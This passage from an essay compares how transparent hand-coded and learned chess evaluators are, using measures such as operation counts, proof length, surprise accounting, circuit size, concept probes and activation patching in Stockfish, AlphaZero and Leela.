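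### Agreement against length of explanation

Since the result depends on the length of the explanation, it makes sense to measure agreement at many lengths. Let $r(e)$ be the player that a given reader can build from an explanation $e$, within a fixed amount of calculation. For a program $P$, the best agreement at a length of up to $L$ words is

$$A_P(L)=\max_{|e|\le L} B\big(P,\,r(e)\big)$$

Plotting this against $L$ gives a curve that never falls, because a longer limit still allows every shorter explanation. The values below are invented to show how two such curves might cross. The two players are equally strong, and the reader already has a working search, so must rebuild only the evaluation.

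| Words allowed | Hand-coded player | Learned player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 48% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 72% |
| 100 million | 100% | 100% |

The learned player in this example follows a few broad preferences, such as giving up pawns for active pieces. A page of text conveys them, and further pages add little until the explanation is long enough to list the weights. The hand-coded player has hundreds of small rules, so no single page conveys much of its behavior, but a long enough text can cover every rule. If we plot length on a logarithmic scale and draw straight lines between the values, the curves cross at about 2,000 words. A coach with an hour to read would learn more about the learned player, while a developer with a month would learn more about the hand-coded one.

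When we average the curves, the player that comes out as more transparent depends on the range of lengths we choose. On the same scale, the learned player leads by about 63 percent to 62 from 100 to 10,000 words, but the hand-coded player leads by 70 to 65 if the range extends to 100,000 words. We could rank the two players without choosing a range only if one curve were at least as high as the other at every length, and higher somewhere. Even then, the ranking would hold only for that reader and those positions.

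Nobody can try every possible explanation, so real measurements would also show only the minimum agreement achievable, set by the best explanation found so far. A low score may mean that the program is opaque, or that nobody has yet explained it well. This matters more for the learned player, because its weights might have a short description that no one has found. The code of a hand-written evaluation is already a complete description of moderate length, in terms its programmers chose. If explanations can be as long as that code, the hand-coded player's evaluation function should therefore score higher, unless someone finds an equally compact account of the network. If explanations are limited to a page or two, either player could score higher.

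## What measures apply to code and networks alike?

A written program and a neural network can be compared on the same scale, without anyone having to read either, by measures such as running time, size, proof length, or the number of parts a task needs. Chess programs rank differently depending on what is counted. AlphaZero examines about a thousandth as many positions per move as Stockfish, but by a rough estimate it does several hundred times as much arithmetic.

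### Running time and size

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) make the simplest proposal in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They follow Lipton's suggestion that simulatability may depend either on the work behind a single decision or on the size of the whole model. They measure the work by the time a computer takes to choose an action, and the size in bytes.

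Both numbers mean little unless the programs are in the same language. Networks usually run on library routines that process whole arrays at once, while other programs may perform one operation at a time. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy, rewriting it as plain Python that lists each operation in order.

Their example is MountainCar, a game in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The policy knows the car's position $s_0$ and velocity $s_1$, and uses three lines of code to score the three possible actions:

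$$\begin{aligned} y_0 &= 0.969\,s_0 - 30.830\,s_1 + 0.575 \quad \text{(push left)}\\ y_1 &= -0.205\,s_0 + 22.592\,s_1 - 0.63 \quad \text{(do nothing)}\\ y_2 &= -0.763\,s_0 + 8.237\,s_1 + 0.054 \quad \text{(push right)} \end{aligned}$$

It then takes the action with the highest score. The whole calculation takes 14 operations: six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons. If the car is near the bottom of the valley, at −0.5, and moving right at 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. If it is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the policy pushes left. In both cases it pushes the way the car is already going, which is how the car builds up enough speed to escape. Anyone can do the 14 operations on paper, but the rule of pushing the way the car is going is not written in any of the three lines.

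Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate larger networks. The policies were weighted sums like the one above, decision trees or small networks. Before unfolding, policies of the same kind got almost the same measurements whatever their size, although earlier studies had found that people consider some trees harder to understand than others. After unfolding, trees ran faster than networks, but networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. A program follows only one path through a tree, so the other branches add to the tree's size but not to its running time.

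The type of policy with the best trade-off between performance and these measures also varied by game. It was a network in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and a tree in the video game Pong, where policies had to be fairly simple to win.

The largest of these networks had only two layers of 16 units, so the results are weak evidence about networks with millions of weights. No people took part either. The evidence that time and size track human understanding is that they led to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a more direct test, which timed 30 people trained in reinforcement learning as they worked out which action a decision tree would choose in Ms. Pac-Man. *ReShap* (2026) sets people a similar task in Atari games. However, the Ms. Pac-Man study used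 only the tree, so it can't show whether people would also take longer over a network.

If transparency is measured by size in bytes, renaming $y_0$ to "score for pushing left" would make the program count as less transparent because it would be longer. Yet the experiment with family relationships showed that familiar names help readers. Stockfish's helpful comments would also count against it.

For chess, the biggest problem is loops. If the number of repetitions depends on the situation, the unfolded program has a different length at every step. Kohler and colleagues leave this unsolved, though they don't consider it a serious limitation. Search is this kind of loop. If Stockfish examines 3.6 billion positions before a move, its unfolded code contains up to 3.6 billion copies of the evaluation function instead of one. The measured size could therefore change by a factor of billions without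 any change to the program.

### How hard it is to answer questions

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, ask how quickly the work of answering a question grows as a model gets larger. Their models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. For a question $Q$, one class of models $C_1$ is strictly more interpretable than another, $C_2$, if

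$$Q(C_1)\in K_1,\qquad Q(C_2)\ \text{is hard for}\ K_2,\qquad K_1\subsetneq K_2$$

$K_1$ and $K_2$ are complexity classes, which group problems by difficulty. The last condition means that $K_2$ contains every problem in $K_1$ and some others. The table shows the results for three questions.

| Question | Decision trees | Weighted sums | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change of inputs that changes the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
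| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the answer? | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

P contains problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems takes time that grows much faster in the worst case. Most computer scientists believe the other two classes are harder still, and the comparisons depend on such unproved beliefs.

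Suppose a program evaluates a position as winning for White, and a player wants to know the smallest change to the position that would reverse the evaluation. If the program uses a weighted sum, it can rank the features by how much each one favors White and change them from the top until the evaluation reverses. This method does not work for a network, because two changes may matter together even if neither matters alone. In the worst case, the program has to try an enormous number of combinations.

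Networks do no better than weighted sums or trees on any of the three questions. Weighted sums are easier than trees on the second question but harder on the third, so neither ranks above the other overall. Barceló and colleagues present this as a limitation of their approach, since the ranking depends on the choice of questions.

Stockfish's classical evaluation isn't a plain weighted sum, so it may not have the advantage that the comparison suggests. It squares the king-danger count, for instance, and its code contains many conditions. Barceló and colleagues prove that a network can imitate any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates without being much larger than the circuit. The reverse also holds, because a computer that runs a network is made of such gates. In the worst case, answering questions about arbitrary code without loops is therefore as hard as answering them about a network. Hand-written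 code is easier to analyze only if it has a simple form, and a learned program of the same form, such as Meep with its weighted sum, is just as easy.

Barceló and colleagues also show that, under a further assumption, finding the smallest change is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, provided that their weights don't have too many digits. This suggests that the smallest change should be easier to find for Stockfish's 2020 network, which has four layers, than for AlphaZero's, which has about 40, though the theorem doesn't cover these networks.

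*Additive Models Explained* (2025) later extended the approach to models that add up separately computed terms, which are closer to the classical evaluation, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extended it to models that combine several smaller ones.

All these results concern growth with size, but a chessboard always has 64 squares. Two particular programs also might not follow the pattern for their classes. An experimenter could instead time the answers to real questions. Kohler and colleagues did this with small networks, using 500 random questions in each game. The time fell exponentially as the networks improved on the researchers' own two measures. Kohler and colleagues left out trees because checking them takes different software, so the times would not have been comparable.

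### Proof length

A third approach measures understanding by how much work it saves in proving how accurate a system is. Testing the system on every possible input is a proof that requires no understanding, but it takes a great deal of computation. Someone who knows how the system works should be able to skip most of those inputs.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small networks that each pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy $b$, so that

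$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] \ge b$$

and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate $b$.

Gross and colleagues found from the weights that the networks attend about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the number one below it, and then copy whatever they attend to. Because of the networks' structure, the researchers need to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the list, and one other. If a network gets all the relevant inputs of this kind right, it must also get the more varied ones right.

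| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Tests inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also uses the attention pattern to group cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shortest proofs needed the most understanding but guaranteed less. Among short proofs of the same type, the guarantee was better for networks that fitted the researchers' description more closely. This is some evidence that the measure tracks an explanation's accuracy as well as its brevity.

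Its weakness is noise, the small errors that any description of a network leaves. These errors mostly don't build up in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way, so the guarantee can fall to nearly zero after a few steps. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with single-layer networks.

They also had to design their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity in many layers as a combination of shared features. In principle, the same procedure would work for any network that has a crosscoder. So far, the proofs give useful guarantees about single layers but not about a whole model.

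Proof length also applies to code, and in chess the proof can be shorter for the network. An evaluation should give the player to move the same score if the players swap colors and the board is turned to match. As cp4space explains, the 2020 network receives each side's pieces in coordinates relative to that player. The swapped position therefore produces the same inputs and must get the same score. This proof takes two sentences and uses none of the ten million weights. Proving the same for the classical evaluation would require checking that every term treats White and Black alike.

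Other properties are easier to prove for the code, because the classical evaluation has separate terms to compare and the network does not. For example, a reader could prove that being a rook ahead always outweighs a small advantage in space by comparing the largest possible values of those two terms.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that supported Gross's work, thinks that proofs are too strict for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that it is often very hard to prove that something has no hidden pattern. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, for example, though it would be strange if they weren't. ARC therefore accepts explanations that assume there is no pattern until someone finds one. It scores them as follows:

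$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

Both parts are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The first part counts how often the explanation relies on something that could have turned out otherwise. The second measures how much the explanation leaves to chance.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs, which looks like 256 coin tosses in a row, or 256 bits. Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR gate. This costs one bit, since it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the total falls to

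$$1 + 256\log_2\frac{1}{0.75} \approx 107 \text{ bits}$$

Someone else notices that the bottom half of the circuit is the opposite of the top half. The last gate therefore computes "A or not A", which is always true. Checking this takes 15 bits for the pattern of NOT gates, 7 for the pairs of AND and OR gates, and 1 for the last gate. Nothing remains to explain, so the total is 23 bits.

Adding the two parts penalizes an explanation that lists every case, unless no shorter one exists. ARC considers a trained network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of selection that went into training it.

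Very few networks have met this standard. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks, some of which find the second-largest number in a list. The smallest that ARC discusses handles two numbers, has 10 weights and makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC's explanation of it takes about 40 bits, and ARC considers the network fully understood. ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but after a lot of work it still has no complete explanation of one with 432. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton proposed the easier target of estimating a network's error by reasoning from its weights, at least as accurately as testing random examples would with the same amount of computation. Even this is hard for networks with a few hundred weights.

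ARC also built some of these networks by hand, which allows a small, clean comparison of hand-coded and learned systems. In the handmade network for two numbers, every weight is +1 or −1. One unit computes $x_1 - x_0$ if that is positive, the other computes $x_0 - x_1$ if that is positive, and the outputs always point to the smaller number. The trained network has the same layout and does the same number of operations, but its weights are less tidy. The two would score equally on running time and almost equally on size, but the handmade one takes only a minute to understand.

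For lists of ten numbers, ARC's handmade network has 22 units and is 99 percent accurate, while the trained one has 16 units and is 95.3 percent accurate. ARC knows how the larger network works but can't fully explain the smaller one, so judging transparency by size would rank these two networks in the wrong order.

Surprise accounting still requires judgment about which observations count as surprising and how many bits to assign to each. In the discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who works on the method conceded that much of it remains "somewhat ambiguous or informal". The method is also far from ready for chess. Anyone applying it to Stockfish's network or to the classical evaluation would first have to explain, in terms of its internal workings, why that evaluator judges positions as well as it does.

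### Circuit size at equal performance

The next measure, circuit size, is one of the few that researchers have already used to compare systems of equal performance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They then took 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as deciding whether text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they switched off parts of the model until only those needed to reach a fixed standard were left, and counted the connections in this remaining circuit. Among models that predicted code equally well, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, dense models.

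The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and a later part copies that information to the end of the text. A circuit for nested brackets computes the depth of nesting by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then close the brackets wrongly. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

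Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. A small circuit can still be hard to understand. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits they worked out in detail, even though they had chosen ones that looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability.

The method checks each circuit only on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) finds circuits in image-recognition networks and gives mathematical guarantees about them over continuous ranges of inputs.

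Researchers can also score a sparse model weight by weight. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) remove one weight at a time and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies and check whether the model's predictions recover, then repeat the test on new text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15 percent of the nonzero weights passed the strictest version of this test, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models.

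This test comes close to a numerical version of Lipton's decomposability, and Stockfish's classical evaluation would probably do very well on it. Removing the bonus of 48 for a rook on an open file would change the scores of positions with such a rook, as a reader of the code would expect. The test shows when a number affects the score, but it doesn't explain why the bonus is 48.

Circuit size is harder to apply to code. An experimenter could remove terms from the classical evaluation until it no longer distinguished an exposed king from a safe one, and do the same with units of the network. But a single term such as king safety involves many operations, whereas each connection in a network is one multiplication. Counting terms would make the code's circuit look smaller, so the experimenter would first have to break both systems down into individual operations.

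### Counting operations in chess

Operation counts are the easiest of these measures to apply to the chess programs. In the 2020 network, the last three layers take 512 × 32, 32 × 32 and 32 × 1 multiplications, or 17,440 steps in total if we count each multiplication and the addition that follows it as one step. The first layer needs no multiplication because its inputs are only 0 or 1. It adds 256 numbers for each of up to 30 pieces besides the kings, from each of two points of view, which makes up to 15,360 additions. A new position therefore takes the 33,000 or so steps mentioned earlier.

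During search, the network rarely starts from scratch because, as Stockfish's developers explain, a typical move changes only part of the calculation. When a knight moves, one input switches off and another switches on in each list, which takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 additions or subtractions. A position then takes about 18,500 steps. Later networks are larger. In *nnue architecture*, a source file from a newer version of Stockfish, the first layer produces 3,072 numbers instead of 256, and the next layer alone can require about 46,000 multiplications, though the program can skip zeros.

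There seems to be no published count of the steps in the classical evaluation. If it takes 50 to 100 steps per piece, a full board of 32 pieces takes 1,600 to 3,200, so 2,000 is a reasonable guess. A low count would fit the evaluation's speed. *Stockfish NNUE* reports that switching to the network roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish searched per second, even though modern processors handle many of the network's numbers at once. According to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the note that accompanied the deletion, the classical evaluation was last used to score nearly decided positions, where its speed was an advantage.

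AlphaZero's network requires far more computation. Each of its 19 blocks has two layers, and each layer computes 256 numbers for every square from the 256 numbers on each square in the 3 × 3 area centered on it. That takes 64 × 256 × 9 × 256, or about 38 million, multiplications per layer, and about 1.4 billion for the 38 layers.

The table shows what these estimates imply for one minute of search at the speeds in the published AlphaZero match, assuming each program evaluates every position it examines. The middle column also depends on the assumption that the 2020 network halves Stockfish's speed.

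| Unit | Stockfish, classical | Stockfish, 2020 network | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | none | 10.5 million | over 22 million |
| Steps to score one position | about 2,000 | about 18,500 | about 1.4 billion |
| Positions in one minute | 3.6 billion | 1.8 billion | 3.6 million |
| Steps in one minute | 7 trillion | 33 trillion | 5,000 trillion |

AlphaZero is a thousand times easier to follow than the classical Stockfish if we count positions, but about 700 times harder if we count arithmetic steps. AlphaZero won the match, so it would need less time to play at equal strength, but even when it won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, it did about 70 times as much arithmetic.

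The two versions of Stockfish are closer. The network version is stronger, so it could match the classical one in less time. On these estimates, it would take fewer steps in total only if it could do so in about a fifth of the time or less. If the classical evaluation takes 4,000 steps, the network version could use up to slightly less than half the time. A match could show how much time it needs, but someone would first have to count the classical evaluation's operations properly.

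Size depends on what counts as part of the program. Deleting the classical evaluation removed about a quarter of Stockfish's code. The version with the network is therefore simpler if a reader has to understand only the code, but far larger if the weights count. Like a large decision tree, though, the network leaves most of its contents unused for any one input. Scoring a position uses at most about 15,000 of the 10.5 million weights in the first layer, because most of the inputs are zero.

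Unfolding would also overstate AlphaZero's complexity. The network applies the same 22 million weights to every square, so writing out each operation makes its description 64 times longer, but a reader who understood how it handles one square would largely understand the other 63.

### When the measures disagree

One response is to rank one system above another only if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. This avoids having to decide how much each measure matters, and it almost gives a ranking of the evaluation functions. The classical evaluation takes fewer steps than the 2020 network, needs no table of ten million weights, and has far more numbers with a short description. But the proof that swapping colors makes no difference is shorter for the network, so if the length of that proof counts as a measure, neither function ranks above the other.

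This makes the rule easy to defeat, because one measure that gives the opposite order, however trivial, is enough to prevent a ranking. The rule therefore requires some agreement beforehand about which measures matter, and the colors example would probably be excluded. The conflict is more serious for whole programs, because the number of positions and the amount of arithmetic are both reasonable measures of how much there is to follow.

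A weighted score always gives a ranking, unless there is an exact tie. Suppose we compare AlphaZero with the classical Stockfish by the logarithms of the two ratios, so that being ten times better on one measure cancels being ten times worse on the other. If positions have weight $w$ and steps have weight $1-w$, AlphaZero's advantage is

$$w\log_{10}1000 - (1-w)\log_{10}700 \approx 3w - 2.85(1-w)$$

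With equal weights, AlphaZero comes out slightly ahead. But if the classical evaluation takes 1,000 steps instead of 2,000, the second ratio rises to 1,400, and Stockfish comes out ahead. The ranking depends on a guess about a few lines of code. Even with exact counts, a small change in the weights could reverse the ranking, and nothing in the programs determines the right weights. The score also partly counts the same thing twice, since the total number of steps is the number of positions times the steps per position.

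Surprise accounting avoids this problem because it measures both of its parts, the size of an explanation and what the explanation leaves out, in bits, so nobody has to choose how to convert between them. However, it doesn't include the time a person needs to use the explanation, and adding that would require a conversion rate between bits and minutes.

The remaining option is to report each measure separately and give no overall ranking. Kohler and colleagues do this with time and size, because neither trees nor networks did better on both. The lack of a ranking matters little to a reader with a definite purpose. Someone checking one score by hand needs the number of steps per position, and someone reviewing every line of a search needs the number of positions.

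Experiments could provide better grounds for choosing weights. Researchers could give readers both hand-coded and learned players, ask them to predict the players' moves, and find out which combination of measures best predicts the readers' accuracy. The Ms. Pac-Man study shows that such tests are feasible, at least for small programs. The weights would hold for similar readers and tasks, but researchers would need further tests to find out whether they also hold for programs as large as Stockfish.

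## How much of a learned player has been understood?

Researchers have found many human chess concepts inside learned players and have traced some of the steps by which one network looks ahead. But nobody can yet describe what such a network has learned in enough detail for a reader to reproduce its scores, whereas the code of a hand-written evaluation provides that description.

Much of this research uses human concepts from Stockfish's hand-coded classical evaluation to interpret learned programs.

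### Probing AlphaZero for human concepts

A probe is a simple model that tries to predict a human concept from a network's internal activity. The experimenter first writes the concept as a function $c$ that gives every position a number, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The network then processes many positions, and the experimenter records the numbers $z$ that one of its layers produces. For a concept with a range of values, the probe can be a weighted sum:

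$$g(z) = w^{\top}z + b$$

The experimenter fits $w$ and $b$ on some of the positions and tests the probe on others. The score, $r^2$, is the share of the concept's variation that the probe predicts. Researchers use the same kind of measure for natural language autoencoders. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute the concept from the locations of the pieces even if the network had not.

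McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. Their 2021 preprint describes how they probed for the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and for 116 concepts of their own, such as forks and pins. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games to fit each probe and 30,000 to test it.

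Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps, a probe halfway through its network predicted Stockfish 8's total score surprisingly well, with an $r^2$ above 0.75. McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's own score from the number of pieces on each side. After 128,000 steps, the best-fitting piece values were close to those that beginners learn. Material became a useful predictor before king safety and mobility did.

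Other concepts were harder to find. Probes did poorly on several that involve pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same color as a bishop. For threats, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The network may use information about threats and then discard it, or later layers may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a grandmaster-level transformer. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent.

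In 12 of the probe's worst errors, it rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's network has to account for such a capture, but Stockfish's evaluation can leave it out because Stockfish's search plays out exchanges before scoring the result. One program's evaluation may therefore include knowledge that the other's search supplies, so comparing evaluations alone is risky.

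A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, because, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, the network may contain something that merely tends to accompany it. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, measured the size of this problem. Pálsson trained Stockfish networks on data that left out a concept, such as being a queen ahead, and had them play against a normally trained network. The loss of strength showed how much the concept mattered. The correlation between this loss and a probe's accuracy on the normal network was only about 0.7. It rose to between 0.83 and 0.92 when Pálsson instead used the difference in probe accuracy between the normal and restricted networks.

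A failed probe doesn't prove the concept is absent, either. In another of Pálsson's experiments, linear probes missed information in a compressed layer even though later layers could reconstruct it. The deeper layers that Lomasov and colleagues studied may therefore contain more human concepts than we would infer from the accuracy figures.

Findings about one trained network also may not apply to another. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening position, two networks gave about a 90 percent probability to a knight move, and the other two gave nearly as much to a pawn move. Both moves are good. Probes for concepts gave much the same results on a second training run as on the first, so a list of concepts may hold for AlphaZero in general even where a prediction of its moves does not.

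The classical evaluation needs no probes, because its code names the concepts it uses.

### Two evaluations in one program

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared the hand-written and learned evaluations in Stockfish 14.1. They took 100,000 random positions from a set that Leela had generated. For each position, they recorded both evaluations' scores without any search, along with the value of each of the thirteen terms in the hand-written evaluation.

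They then looked for the weighted sum of those terms that came closest to the network's score:

$$\hat{f}(s) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{13} w_i\,c_i(s)$$

This simple stand-in is called a surrogate model. A surrogate of this form fits the classical evaluation essentially perfectly, because the classical score is the sum of the terms, but it explained less than half of the variation in the network's scores. The fitted weights differed most from the classical ones for space, king safety and "winnable", a term that lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win.

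A weight alone doesn't show how much a term matters, since a term with a large weight may hardly vary. The terms also overlap. For example, a player with an extra pawn is more likely to have a passed pawn. Pálsson and Björnsson therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors.

Suppose that material alone explains 50 percent of the variation in a score, passed pawns alone explain 30 percent, and both together explain 60 percent. If we add material first, it contributes 50 points and passed pawns add 10. If we add passed pawns first, each contributes 30. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which gives 40 points to material and 20 to passed pawns. With $n$ terms, the formula is

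$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all terms, and $v(S)$ is the $r^2$ obtained from the terms in $S$ together. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the terms in $S$ come before term $i$. Pálsson and Björnsson estimated these values by sampling. The table combines the five small terms for individual kinds of piece, and its last row gives the column totals.

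| Term | Classical evaluation | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Sum | 1.000 | 0.749 |

Material ranks first in both evaluations. King safety differs most strikingly, with a value of 0.086 for the classical evaluation and 0.019 for the network.

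The network's Shapley values should add up to the $r^2$ of all the terms together, so the table implies that the classical terms explain about 75 percent of the variation, while the other calculation gives less than half. Pálsson and Björnsson don't explain the discrepancy. They may have used different positions or scaled the scores differently in the two calculations. Until someone repeats the work, the unexplained part could be anything from a quarter to somewhat more than half.

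Despite the low value for king safety, the network seems to evaluate it differently from the classical evaluation, and more accurately. Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side was clearly ahead. The classical evaluation often overstated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately. In two of the published examples, it favored the attacker for this reason, while the network correctly favored the defender slightly.

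The learned version recognized some tactics without searching. In one position it accounted for a knight fork, and in another for a pawn that would promote with check. The classical version has to search ahead to find these.

### Does the old vocabulary explain the gap?

A low $r^2$ doesn't by itself show that the network is opaque. Suppose a programmer replaced the classical king-safety term with ten clearly named ones. A reader could follow all ten, but the original thirteen terms would explain less of the new score than of the old one. The surrogate measures how well one particular set of terms, taken from a weaker evaluation, explains the network's score.

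The examples of disagreement suggest that part of the gap comes from concepts the surrogate lacks. Chess players have long had words for forks, promotions and mating attacks, but the classical evaluation covers them only partly because the search can find them. An experimenter could add such concepts to the surrogate, perhaps starting with the 116 that McGrath and colleagues wrote, and see how far $r^2$ rises.

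Another part may come from the form of the surrogate. A weighted sum can't give a threat more weight when the king is exposed. Adding the product of every pair of terms would allow this, but thirteen terms make 78 pairs, which would make the surrogate much harder for a reader to use. The network also uses one of eight sets of later layers, depending on the number of pieces on the board, so a separate surrogate for each set might fit better.

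Whatever remained unexplained after these changes would be better evidence of opacity. It would include the network's mistakes, and it could also include ideas that no player has had yet, or thousands of small adjustments with no description shorter than the weights themselves. A reader today understands none of this, including any parts that a better vocabulary could later explain. The network's evaluation is therefore currently less transparent than the classical one, but an $r^2$ of one half doesn't mean that it is half opaque.

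### Looking ahead inside Leela's network

Probes can find information in a network, but showing that the network uses it requires other methods. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of Leela's network that proposes moves, running it without its usual search program. On its own, this network is rated over 2600 on Lichess, which is very strong but well below the full program.

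Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A player who finds the sacrifice by calculation has to think of the rook move before playing the knight move. The researchers wanted to know whether the network does something similar.

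The main method, activation patching, has three steps. First, the network processes the puzzle. Then it processes an altered version, in which one small change, such as an extra piece, spoils the solution. Finally, the experimenter runs the original puzzle again but replaces the activity for one square in one layer with the activity from the altered version. If the network now gives the right move a much lower probability, the original activity for that square held information the network needed.

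The network has separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so this test can locate the information precisely. In the tenth layer, replacing the activity of the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, had an average effect of only 0.55.

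Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the landing square of the later move back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less. The network computes about 1.5 million such numbers for each position. A probe also predicted the landing square of the player's next move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random weights.

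These results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. They don't show how often it does so, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were hard to solve without looking ahead. The researchers also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and couldn't state the network's full procedure.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines and found traces of moves up to the seventh half-move, though the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low. The network also seemed to consider more than one line. When Cruz disturbed the squares that mattered for one good line, the network often switched to another. But the mechanism varied with the position. The component that carries information back to the first move was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and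 much less important in other puzzles. A complete account may therefore need many special cases, as a description of Stockfish's search does.

Finding a mechanism is not enough to predict the network's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapts the logit lens, which converts the activity of an intermediate layer into move probabilities, as if the network ended there. It reports 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the complete network chose another. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these "forgotten" puzzles. In 87 percent of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

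Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers overvalued safety. To test this, they calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change the hand-written terms of Stockfish 8. Early and middle layers favored moves that created threats, while later layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers then shifted the activity in a late layer to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

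This success weakens Grünke's claim that programmers wouldn't know what to change if AlphaZero made a strange move. Sandmann and colleagues found a useful change and could say in chess terms what it did. But they can't yet say how the network implements its preference for safety, and their repair was crude, since it introduced 129 new failures. Stockfish can also miss a sacrifice when a rule cuts off a promising line, but a programmer can find that rule in the code and see exactly when it applies.

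The full Leela program found the forgotten solutions when it had enough time to search. So a correct explanation of the network's choice may still wrongly predict what Leela will play.

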